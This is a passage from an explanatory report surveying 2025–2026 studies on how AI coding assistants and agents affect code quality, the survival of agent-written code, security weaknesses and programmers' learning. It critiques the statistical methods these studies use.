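The paper's text says 64.5%, which can't be right alongside its own table of coefficients. At that rate a single doubling would cancel Cursor's entire gain, yet the paper also says that cancelling it takes roughly a threefold increase. The coefficients support the second statement. Output returns to its old level when

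2.84 × k^(−0.718) = 1, so k = 2.84^(1/0.718) ≈ 4.3

Complexity would have to reach 4.3 times its starting level. By the same calculation, warnings would have to reach 5.9 times theirs, and doubling them reduces the number of lines by 33%, not the 50.3% stated in the text.

Suppose Ana's project normally adds 1,000 lines a month and has a complexity score of 500 when the team adopts Cursor:

| Complexity score | Lines added next month |
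|---|---|
| 500 (unchanged) | 2,840 |
| 710 (up 42%, the average in the study) | 2,210 |
| 1,000 (doubled) | 1,730 |
| 2,140 (4.3 times) | 1,000 |

With the average rise in complexity, Ana's team should still write more than twice as much code as before, but the real projects were writing code at their usual rate again within two months. Technical debt therefore explains only a small part of the lost speed. People giving up on the tool, or running out of easy things to build with it, probably explains more. He et al. concede in their discussion that debt alone is unlikely to account for the slowdown, though their abstract calls it one of the "major factors".

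The researchers also examined what drives warnings and complexity. Growth in the codebase accounted for nearly all of both, so most of the increase would be expected in any project that grew as fast. Once they allowed for that growth, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%.

### Weak points in the quality results

Difference-in-differences comes in several versions, and He and colleagues tried three. All three agree that Cursor increased the number of lines added, but they disagree about quality:

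| Version | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | +30% | +42% |
| Older standard method | +18% | +26% |
| Separate estimate for each month's adopters | −10% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) |

The researchers suggest that the last method had too few projects in each monthly group to detect an effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because its 95% intervals reach only +14% for warnings and +20% for complexity, below the lower ends of the main analysis's intervals. So the methods conflict, perhaps because they adjust differently for things that change after adoption, such as codebase size. The researchers advise caution about the quality results, but they do so in an appendix that most readers won't see.

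Warnings are also an imprecise measure of faults. The 30% figure counts a badly named variable the same as a security hole, which can be far more serious. In a sample of 195,010 warnings, the average project gained about 112 more new warnings a month after adoption than before. The biggest increases were in naming conventions, leftover clutter such as commented-out code, complexity and style. Logic errors and security problems together made up about 4 of the 112. The sample has no comparison group, so it can't show that Cursor caused these increases.

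### The same test on newer agents

Three of the researchers repeated the exercise with agents that open their own pull requests, mostly adopted between April and July 2025. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, split the projects by whether they already showed traces of an AI editor such as Cursor:

| Outcome | No earlier AI editor (401 projects) | Earlier AI editor (117 projects) |
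|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

This time the extra speed lasted for the six months the researchers tracked, but only in projects where agents were the first visible AI tool. Better models may be the reason. The selection rule probably contributed too, because it included only projects with at least ten pull requests from agents, which excluded those that tried agents briefly and gave up.

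Complexity rose in both groups. But among projects that had used an AI editor, it was already elevated two months before the first agent pull request, so agents can't have caused all of the increase. Agarwal and colleagues used the same statistical method as the main Cursor analysis, so their study shows that the result recurs with other tools and projects, but not whether the method is right.

Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these projects in *A Few Pages of Markdown* to see whether written instructions for the agent make a difference. Among projects with no earlier AI editor, complexity rose 53% in repositories without instruction files and 27% in those with them. Warnings rose 24% without the files and 14% with them. Both groups made more commits.

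That looks like an easy fix, but it's too early to conclude that it works. A rough calculation from the published standard errors, treating the two groups as independent, suggests that chance alone would produce a gap in complexity this large about one time in five. The timing is also a problem, because only about 4% of the projects with such files had written any before they adopted agents. Teams that write instructions may also review code more strictly or pay for better models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reasonably present the result as a hypothesis for others to test.

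All of this evidence ends in November 2025. Nobody has repeated the analysis with the much stronger agents of late 2026. Those agents could plausibly write simpler code, or just a lot more of it.

### Handing the code to somebody else

SonarQube's scores are supposed to predict how hard code is to change. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested that difficulty directly in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then gave the finished programs to randomly chosen new participants, who had to extend them without AI.

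The new participants took about as long and produced code of similar quality whether or not the original author had used an assistant. Any benefit or harm was small and very uncertain. The original authors who used an assistant had finished faster, with a median time saving of 30.7%, but they weren't randomly assigned to use one. Borg and colleagues registered their plan in advance, unlike the companies in the Copilot trials. Their quality score, CodeHealth, is a product of CodeScene, where Borg works, but the time measure doesn't depend on it.

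This result and the Cursor study's can both be true if assisted code is about as easy to work with as other code, feature for feature, and quality declines because there is so much more of it. The growth of the codebase explained most of the decline in quality in the Cursor data. In the experiment, each original author built the same feature, so the assistant had little opportunity to add extra code. An extra 9% of complexity could also easily go unnoticed in an experiment of this size.

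The experiment also covers only one handover of one feature, so debt that takes a year to build up wouldn't appear in it. Borg and colleagues ran it in late 2024, before agents were common. It can't measure how often developers later rewrite or delete the lines an agent wrote, because that requires tracking those lines over time.

### What teams report about failures

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys people in the software industry about how well their teams deliver. Nearly 5,000 people answered the survey for DORA (2025). More AI use was associated with higher throughput, meaning that teams delivered changes faster and more often. It was also associated with more instability, which covers changes that break something for users and unplanned releases to fix bugs. A year earlier, AI use had been associated with lower throughput, as RedMonk (2025) points out, but also with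 more instability.

All of the survey's figures come from respondents' recollections. Respondents estimated the percentage of changes that caused a problem by picking a band such as 8–16% or 16–32%, so a team whose failure rate rose from 9% to 15% would pick the same band both times. They also tended to say that AI had improved their code, which seems inconsistent with more failures unless they were judging their own code and not what happened after release. The survey also can't show whether AI caused the failures, since teams already in trouble may turn to AI for help.

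Using company records rather than developers' recollections, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents. The DORA survey is therefore weak evidence that AI makes software less reliable, and better evidence that many teams have not gained both speed and stability from the tools. In *DORA 2025*, Harvey (2025) attributes the loss of stability to weak foundations, and about 40% of respondents were in groups that did well on both speed and stability. DORA (2026) is a framework for calculating the return on investment in AI tools, not a new survey, so the 2025 responses are still the latest.

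### When saved time is borrowed

Whether an assistant's time saving lasts depends on how often people come back to the code. Suppose an agent saves Ana three hours on a change but nests the logic more deeply than necessary, and each developer who later edits that function needs ten extra minutes to understand it. Then

lasting saving = 180 minutes − 10 minutes × number of later edits

The saving is gone after 18 edits. If the team edits the function twice a year, that takes nine years, so Ana's three hours are close to a real gain. If somebody edits it every week, the saving is gone in about four months, and the team loses time on every edit after that. Spending an hour simplifying the code before review would have left a lasting saving of two hours. If the code is a prototype that the team throws away, later edits don't reduce the saving.

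Ana's colleagues do most of the work of reducing the technical debt, so her own records will show a saving whatever happens. The debt is only the complexity that a feature didn't need, since somebody has to maintain a feature customers wanted no matter who wrote it. Agents could also make the debt easier to reduce, if they can work through tangled code faster than a person can. He et al. note that complexity scores were designed for code written by people and may penalise some machine-written code unfairly. But somebody still has to understand the function when the agent gets it wrong.

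### Testing and design

Students can learn to see this cost by working on their own code for longer than one assignment. A teacher could have them build a feature with an agent, then add a second feature to the same code a month later without one, and see where they get stuck. Design here mostly means keeping each part simple enough that the next change touches little else, so a good exercise is to simplify the agent's draft while every test still passes and compare the complexity score before and after. This only works if the tests are good. Students need to write some of them before seeing the agent's code, or they'll tend to test what it does instead of what it should do. Employers can use these skills too. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), the company responded to the extra changes by reworking its testing, its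 monitoring of live software and its ability to undo a bad release. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues recommend that teams write down their rules and coding standards before agents arrive or soon afterwards. The evidence that such files improve the code is limited, but writing one makes a student decide what good code in her project looks like, which she needs to know to review an agent's work.

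## What happens to agent-written code after it is merged

The handover experiment by Borg and colleagues tested one new feature in a small application. To learn what happens over months, researchers have to track each line an agent added to real projects. Several groups did this in 2026, but their results differ on whether developers change agent-written code later than human code, at about the same rate, or sooner. Much of the disagreement comes from how each group measured this.

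### Following a line of code

Suppose an agent adds a line to Ana's discount-code file and her team merges it. The line "survives" until a later commit changes or deletes it. If a colleague inserts ten lines higher up, the agent's line moves from line 40 to line 50, and a program that checks only line 40 will find different text there and record a change that never happened. It is better to follow the line through moves and renamed files, using Git's record of which commit last touched each line.

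Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tracked the same 276,000 lines in two ways, by position and by following the lines themselves. By the end of 2025, 64.5% of the human-written lines had changed according to the first method, compared with 29% according to the second. A manual check of about 300 lines suggested that roughly two in three of the changes recorded by position weren't real.

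Many lines are still unchanged when a study ends, and the researchers know only that those lines lasted at least that long. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive at the end of a trial, deals with this by looking at the rate of change among lines that haven't changed yet. The usual summary is the hazard ratio:

hazard ratio = daily chance that an unchanged agent line changes ÷ the same chance for a human line

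If developers change 8 of every 10,000 untouched agent-written lines each day, and 10 of every 10,000 human-written lines, the hazard ratio is 0.8. At those rates, 13.4% of the agent-written lines and 16.5% of the human-written lines will have changed after 180 days. A ratio above 1 means that agent-written lines change sooner, and a confidence interval that includes 1 means that the data are consistent with no difference. A change doesn't necessarily mean the code was bad, since developers also edit good code to add features.

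### Four studies that disagree

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed every line added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They compared agent and human lines within the same project and found no clear overall difference in how soon the lines were changed (hazard ratio 1.11, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). When they sorted the later commits by purpose, corrective changes, meaning bug fixes, security fixes and reversals, affected agent lines at 1.49 times the human rate (1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines, a small absolute difference.

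The projects differed widely. Agent code fared worse, relative to human code, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of unreviewed merges was associated with a hazard ratio about 6% higher. This is consistent with the case for careful review, but the association was barely statistically significant, and together the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller tested explained only 6% of the variation.

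Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, seem to have found the opposite. They compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects. In their first month, the agent files received about half as many commits as the human files. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of later commits to agent files and 16.8% of those to human files, while new features were more common in the agent files. The researchers classified the commits with an automated tool that is right about 78% of the time.

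Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, searched for pull requests that repaired an earlier one. They found such a fix within 30 days for 3.7% of merged agent pull requests and 2.3% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (1.10 to 2.39). This may be an overestimate, because they searched only AIDev, a public collection that holds agents' pull requests but just a sample of human ones. People wrote most of the fixes to human code, so the search was more likely to miss those fixes.

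*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared five agents separately. Developers reversed 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests within 90 days and 14.5% of Devin's, compared with 11.5% of human ones. The rates for Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot could not be distinguished from the human rate. Differences between products were larger than the difference between agents and people. However, tasks were not randomly assigned, so Codex may have received easier ones. At least 8,000 of Codex's 17,756 pull requests also came from projects outside the human comparison group. The study identified reversals from commit messages and probably counted some that undid a different change to the same file.

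Sawada, Takerngsaksiri, Kraishan and Rahman all used the AIDev dataset, so their results aren't independent of one another. The agent code they studied dates from December 2024 to July 2025, and today's agents are much better.

### 88 analyses of the same code

Rahman and colleagues examined how much of this conflict comes from how the studies measure survival. Their earlier paper, *Will It Survive?* (2026), found that agent code lasted longer than human code in the same projects, but only when each pull request counted equally. They then reanalyzed the same 854,139 lines, which 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 repositories, and varied nine choices that any such study has to make. Combining the choices that affect survival gave 88 analyses.

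They class Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code as supervised by a person, and Devin, which takes on whole tasks, as autonomous. They based this on how the products are supposed to work, since the data don't show how closely anyone was watching. Demirer and colleagues would call many of the Copilot and Codex pull requests asynchronous too.

These are some of the hazard ratios against human code:

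| Choice | Supervised agents | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Every line counts equally | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Every pull request counts equally | 0.72 | 1.19 |
| Every block of adjacent lines counts equally | 0.83 | 1.56 |
| Every line counts, including generated files | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Every line counts, only pull requests with eight months of follow-up | – | 1.70 |
| Every line counts, compared only within the same project | 0.81 | 1.06 |

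Only two of these ratios, 0.72 and 1.56, differ clearly from 1. The fourth row is odd because some projects store files that a tool generates and rewrites in full. Nearly all of these generated lines were in human pull requests, most of them in a single file, so each rebuild looked like developers discarding human code.

Devin's code looks durable when counted by line but short-lived when counted by pull request, largely because of one pull request. It added 36,537 lines to a project called pdfme, 42% of all the Devin lines in the study, and developers later changed fewer than 5% of them. Counting by pull request gives it the same weight as a two-line fix. Both methods are valid, but counting by line describes the typical line and counting by pull request describes the typical contribution, so readers need to know which one a headline refers to.

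In 24 of the 44 analyses of supervised agents, the agents' code lasted clearly longer than human code. Another 19 showed no clear difference, and in one the agents' code changed sooner. The estimated rate of change was lower for agent code in 42 of the 44, and the two exceptions tracked lines by position, which is unreliable, so the direction of the effect is solid for this set of code. But most of the effect comes from Copilot, whose lines changed at about 0.65 times the human rate in the same projects. The intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all included a ratio of 1, meaning no difference from human code, and Claude Code contributed only 31 pull requests.

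For Devin, 40 of the 44 analyses found no clear difference, three found that its code was changed sooner, and one found that its code lasted longer. These counts include a correction that many studies omit, and Devin's results look very different without it.

### Lines that change together

Suppose a researcher tracks 1,000 agent-written lines in each of ten projects. Nine teams leave the code alone, while the tenth drops a feature and deletes all 1,000 lines in one commit. Overall, 10% of the agent-written lines have been deleted.

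If the researcher treats the 10,000 lines as separate pieces of evidence, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9.4% to 10.6%. Compared with a loss of 8% for human lines, the difference would look far too large to be chance. But the agent-written lines disappeared because one team decided to remove a feature that customers didn't want, so the difference isn't evidence about agents. If the researcher counts projects instead, the rate is one in ten, which is compatible with anything from under 1% to about 45%.

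Clustering the standard errors by project corrects this by calculating the uncertainty from the variation between projects. In the Rahman data, it made the standard error for Devin nearly 50 times larger. With every line counted equally, Devin's hazard ratio of 0.90 had an interval from 0.88 to 0.91 before the correction and from 0.43 to 1.89 after it.

Half of the 44 Devin analyses compared its code with human code from all projects at once:

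| How the uncertainty was calculated | Devin's code changed sooner | No clear difference | Devin's code lasted longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line independent | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Clustered by project | 3 | 18 | 1 |

With the first method, a study could report either conclusion with great confidence, depending on its other analysis choices. Rahman and colleagues also shuffled the labels "Devin" and "human" among the pull requests 500 times and repeated every analysis. About a third of the shuffles gave at least three "sooner" results, so chance could explain the three that remain. For the supervised agents, fewer than 1% of shuffles had as many "longer" results as the real data.

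This doesn't show that Devin's code lasts as long as human code. Only 31 projects contained both, so the comparison could detect a difference only if developers changed Devin's lines at less than a third, or more than three times, the human rate.

The claim about bug fixes has the same problem of method. Many studies label a commit by the words in its message, but one commit in the data begins with "fix:" although it only restyled 128 of Devin's lines to satisfy a formatting check. Rahman and colleagues labelled 618 commits by hand, and keyword rules matched these labels much less often than language models did. With the models' labels, corrected for their known errors, about a quarter of later commits were bug fixes, whether agents or humans had written the code. Rahman and colleagues also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on the lines in their own data. The rate of corrective work was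 0.68 times the human rate with keyword-first labels and 1.37 times with the models' labels, and neither was distinguishable from the human rate.

The re-run doesn't refute Xia and Miller, because they used more careful rules, which matched a person's labels almost perfectly on 100 commits. Agent code from 2025 probably needed somewhat more repair than human code, but the evidence is weak, since the intervals in the two studies that found this start at 1.05 and 1.10.

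### Who does the maintenance

Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83% of the later commits to agent-created files, and Rahman and colleagues found that people made 88% of the commits that changed agent-written lines. However, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 70% of the fixes to agent pull requests came from the agent that wrote the pull request.

The studies counted different things. Fixes are a small part of maintenance, and the sample of human pull requests probably missed some fixes by people. People do most of the follow-up work on agent-written code, and when an agent does return to the code, it is nearly always the one that wrote it. Agents' share of follow-up pull requests was highest for those made to Devin's code within a week, at 30% or 38% depending on how Rahman and colleagues counted them. Half of Devin's changes to its own code came within three days of the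 merge, and in a sample of 20, 14 were still part of the original job, which is closer to finishing the job late than to maintenance.

The human share may have fallen since. In Xia and Miller's data, which run to May 2026, agent commits accounted for nearly half of the replaced agent-written lines. They counted a commit as an agent's if its message named one as co-author, so an edit that a developer requested from Claude Code and checked herself would be included. Agents are also doing more of this work than they were in 2025.

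All these comparisons assume that the code labeled human was written by people. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) combined several kinds of evidence to find 850,157 Claude Code commits in public projects. Searching for the agent's account name alone would have found only 3.3% of them. Rahman and colleagues examined 200 of the pull requests in their human group and estimated that 5.5% showed signs of an AI tool that AIDev had missed. Such checks cannot count agent code that leaves no trace. Hidden agent code makes the two groups look more alike, so the real differences, in either direction, could be larger than the published ones.

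### Security weaknesses

A security weakness can sit in a program for years without anyone needing to edit the line, so how long code survives is a very poor measure of its security. Researchers look for weaknesses with programs that search code for risky patterns, and again the results conflict. Xia and Miller used a scanner called Semgrep and got 1.14 times as many warnings per line in agent code as in human code, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. Kraishan used a simpler set of patterns and found at least one match in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Well over half of those agent pull requests came from Codex, which had a low rate. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its typical pull request was also more than nine times as long as a human one, so the scanner had far more code to search.

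*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that 98.5% of agent pull requests that attracted no discussion left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. This is a net figure, so it would include a change that removed one weakness and added another. The weaknesses that do get in tend to be familiar. Rabbi and Turzo (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 675 agent pull requests that dealt with security and found that some introduced new problems, typically injection, where an attacker's input runs as a command, and path traversal, where a file request reaches outside the folder it should stay in.

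In the largest count, *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran scanners on code before and after 302,600 AI-written commits. They found 484,366 new issues, 89% of which were untidy code rather than faults or security risks. About 23% of the issues they tracked were still in the latest versions of the projects. It's hard to say whether that is high without the same figure for human commits.

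The best evidence on current agents is an experiment in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether agents copy weaknesses from the surrounding code. The researchers took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a programmer had once made a memory error, such as copying data into a fixed space without checking that it fits. They removed the code there and asked an agent to write a replacement. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project included the safety check.

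| Where the similar code was | Secure results from GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Safe | 91% |
| Unsafe | 42% |

All five models did worse, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, with an average drop of 35 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop. In a second experiment, the agents wrote a new web application alongside finished ones that they did not need to consult. Compared with working without them, insecure applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by about 3 points, and secure ones raised it by about 4.

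Telling agents to follow the project's existing style increased their copying of existing bugs, so a team that puts this in its instruction file may be spreading old mistakes faster. Warning agents not to bring in bugs from existing code reduced the copying but did not stop it. When the researchers asked the agents to check their own insecure code for bugs, the agents identified the weakness in 70% of cases, so they often had the knowledge to avoid the mistake.

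This is strong evidence that context matters, because the researchers changed nothing else. The size of the effect in everyday work is much less certain, because the 35 points come from 20 tasks in five projects, chosen because each had a known weakness and similar code nearby. People also copy from nearby code, and the study had no human group for comparison. Even so, repairing an old weakness also removes an example that agents would otherwise follow.

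### Code that nobody dares to touch

A line of code may survive unchanged because it is good, because nobody uses that part of the program, or because the developers who could improve it don't understand it and are afraid of breaking something. Sawada and colleagues warn that developers may be avoiding agent-written code for the last of these reasons. The Cursor studies found that projects grew more complex after adopting the tool, which makes this worry reasonable. Repository records can't settle the question because they show when somebody changed a line but not why others left it alone. A hazard ratio of 0.65 for Copilot's code could mean that the code needed fewer changes or that it didn't get all the changes it needed. To find out, researchers would have to ask developers to modify old agent-written code and see how well they do, much as Borg and colleagues did with fresh code.

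When agent-written code fails, a person will often have to repair it. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which Copilot replaced a number in a test program with a named constant, `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC`, but never defined it. The program failed when it reached that line, and a maintainer added the definition three weeks later. Most faults are harder to find, and students rarely get to practise on them because coursework usually means debugging their own recent code. A better exercise would give students an unfamiliar, medium-sized project, partly written by agents, and a user's bug report. They would reproduce the fault, trace it to the commit that caused it, and say what they think is wrong before asking an assistant anything. Then they would write a test that fails because of the fault, repair the fault, and search the rest of the project for the same mistake, since an agent may have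 copied it or may copy it later. None of these studies tested such training, but it would give students practice at repair, which people were still mostly doing themselves, and students couldn't rely on recognising their own code.

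## Learning a new library with and without AI: a randomised trial

Developers learn to find faults largely by making them. When a developer's own code produces an error, she has to work out what she misunderstood. If an assistant writes working code for her, she misses that practice, which she may need later when the assistant gets something wrong. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether this happens to programmers learning an unfamiliar tool. They ran the trial through a research fellowship at Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and so had no commercial reason to want the result they got.

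### Two tasks and a quiz

Suppose Ana's online shop has to check stock with three suppliers, and each takes two seconds to reply. A program that contacts them one at a time needs six seconds. With asynchronous programming (unrelated to asynchronous agents), the program contacts the others while it waits for the first reply, so the whole job takes about two seconds. Trio is a Python library, or package of ready-made code, for writing such programs.

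The researchers recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week and had never used Trio. Of these, 29 had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less, though Anthropic describes the group as mostly junior. The researchers randomly gave 26 of them access to an AI assistant, a chat window next to their code that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o. The assistant could see what they had written and would produce a complete, correct solution to either task if asked. Both groups had a short introduction to Trio and could search the web.

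Participants had 35 minutes to write a timer that printed a line every second while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. The researchers asked them to work as fast as possible, told them a quiz would follow, and paid everyone $150 regardless of the result. The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points, and participants could not use AI. It asked them to explain concepts, predict what a piece of code would do, and find bugs. The researchers left out questions on writing code because anyone can get the syntax from an assistant.

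In the first two pilots, about 35% and then 25% of the control group used AI when they weren't supposed to, so the researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. In the last pilot, with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster, but several people without AI had got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. The researchers added syntax hints for the main trial, and most of the time saving disappeared. Some of the time saved in the pilot was probably time that people without AI spent looking things up.

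### What "17% lower" means

Participants took about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it, so AI may have saved slightly more than two minutes.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. Anthropic's summary gives the gap as "17% lower", which means 17 percentage points; the AI group's score was about a quarter lower in relative terms. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 of the 27 points, or about 15 percentage points, so 17 is a little high.

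The effect size was d = 0.738, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread around the average). The groups still overlapped considerably. If you picked one person at random from each, the one who had used AI would score higher about 30% of the time. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the gap of roughly 4 to 27 percentage points, so the loss could be trivial or very large. People without AI did better on average at every level of experience.

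### Why debugging suffered most

The gap was largest on questions about finding bugs and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. Both groups had read plenty of Trio code during the tasks, which may be why the gap in code reading was smallest. But the median participant without AI ran into three errors, while the median participant with AI ran into one. Of the 12 people who finished both tasks without an error, ten had AI.

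Some of those errors teach a lot about Trio. Suppose Ana writes `check_stock(supplier)` where she should have written `await check_stock(supplier)`. Python prints a warning that the call was never awaited. To fix this, she has to understand that calling an async function only sets up the work and doesn't run it. The control group met errors like this far more often, and the quiz covered the same ideas.

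This explanation is plausible, but the researchers hadn't planned the breakdown by question type, and they didn't randomise how many errors people met. Within each group, people who spent longer actively coding scored lower, probably because experienced programmers worked faster and already knew more. So the recordings can't show that any particular person learned more by struggling more.

### Six ways of using the assistant

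Shen and Tamkin sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| What participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts, and wrote and fixed the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
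| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. These results don't establish that the assistant does no harm to people who ask it for explanations.

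However, participants chose how to use AI, and stronger programmers may have been more likely to ask about concepts. Suppose the style of use made no difference and AI lowered everyone's score by 17 points. With this spread of scores, the stronger half of a group would average about 84% without AI and the weaker half about 50%. Subtracting 17 points gives 67% and 33%, almost exactly what the researchers saw. That would require style to match ability nearly perfectly, which is unlikely, so style probably does matter, but the trial can't show how much. The 86% comes from only two people, and cause and effect may be reversed in the bottom row, since people who don't understand their code have more reason to keep asking for repairs.

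Still, the seven who asked the AI only about concepts took 22 minutes, less than the average without AI. Asking the AI how a library works and trying to fix an error before handing it over are precautions that take a learner little time.

### Would a better test change the result?

Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, makes several objections from a working software engineer's point of view, including one about speed. Nine participants retyped the assistant's code by hand, and four more retyped some of it. Without these people, AI users were about 25% faster. This is a fair point about what the tool can do, but dropping people afterwards undoes the randomisation, because the retypers may have been slower anyway. Retyping didn't help them learn either, as they scored about the same as people who pasted.

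Goedecke also asks why the researchers used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, when much better ones existed. This probably matters little for the quiz, because the assistant could already solve both tasks. A better model would make fewer mistakes, leaving users even less to fix. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat does for the same reason.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game with either an agent that edited the files or a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines. The agent group's games met more of the requirements, but these students did much worse on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally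 good, those who had used the chatbot did better. Students who accepted the agent's edits file by file understood more than those who let them all through, but still less than the average chatbot user. The experiment can't show how an agent compares with no AI, because the comparison group also had AI. It used GPT-4.1, and none of these experiments tested the agents of late 2026.

A quiz taken minutes after a task can't show what people will remember in a month. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, also tested students two days later. They had 55 students write three short C programs with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search, then asked ten questions about the work. The ChatGPT group got 41% right immediately and 39% two days later, compared with 53% and 52% for the web search group. The gap lasted two days, but some of the questions were about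 details of the submitted code, which nobody needs to remember for long. The ChatGPT group also spent about a third less time on the programs, which may explain part of the gap. A difference in time can't explain much of the gap in the Trio trial, where the two groups took nearly the same time.

The Trio trial was small, with 52 people, and these two experiments were no bigger. But all three found effects in the same direction, as did the last pilot. It seems likely that using AI really does reduce understanding right after the task, at least when people are in a hurry.

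### Does it matter if nobody learns Trio?

Goedecke accepts that people who delegate to AI learn less, but argues that this may not matter much. Employers pay developers to deliver working software, and a developer who learns less from each task may learn more overall if she completes more tasks.

By a rough estimate, the AI group didn't save enough time to make up for learning less per task. Its quiz average was 75% of the other group's, so if learning added up across tasks, its members would need to do a third more tasks to learn as much. At the speeds measured, they would do only 9% more. The four people who delegated everything worked fast enough to do 28% more tasks, but they scored 58% as well as the group without AI and would need to do 72% more. On work where an agent saves most of the time, people could do enough extra tasks to learn more overall. But learning probably doesn't add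 up this neatly, since people may never learn from ten shallow encounters with a library what they would learn from one difficult bug.

Another answer is that people need to understand code to catch an assistant's mistakes. The Trio quiz tested this only through questions. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write one short Java method alone and another with a chat assistant. They then planted faults in both methods and asked the participants to find them. Participants worked 20% faster on the code they had written alone and found 11% more of the faults. Writing with the assistant had been significantly quicker, so in a real project the time saved might still outweigh the slower repair. Participants who had relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task understood their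 code significantly less well.

A developer's knowledge of Trio will be worth much less if agents can find nearly all of their own mistakes. The 2025 and 2026 data on agent-written code don't yet show that they can.

### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Half could use AI, and about 70% of those did, nearly always ChatGPT. All students then took a short test without AI. A week later they took another test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

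| | No AI access | Gain from AI access | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test straight after | 56.3% | +7.2 points | 0.28 (p = 0.021) |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | +3.9 points | 0.21 (p = 0.068) |

The tests had five and ten questions, so both gains amount to a bit more than a third of a question. Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the immediate test, and excluding those who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so rule-breaking did not affect the smaller gain there, but chance could more easily explain it.

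Here too, the benefit varied with how students used the tool. About 61% of users had the AI only help them understand, and a week later they were still 0.24 standard deviations ahead of the control group. The roughly 9% who had it do the work were 0.24 behind. The second group had only about six students, and students had again chosen their own approach, so this evidence is no better than that for the six patterns in the Trio trial.

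Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (0.08 to 0.29). AI doesn't always harm learning, although Maier and colleagues found no reliable gain when they pooled studies of programming students.

### Ten thousand competitive programmers

All of these experiments lasted days at most. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming puzzles and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao distinguishes using AI as a substitute, where it solves the puzzle and the learner gets no practice, from using it as a complement, where it explains or hints but the learner still solves the puzzle. Both uses leave the same correct answers on the site.

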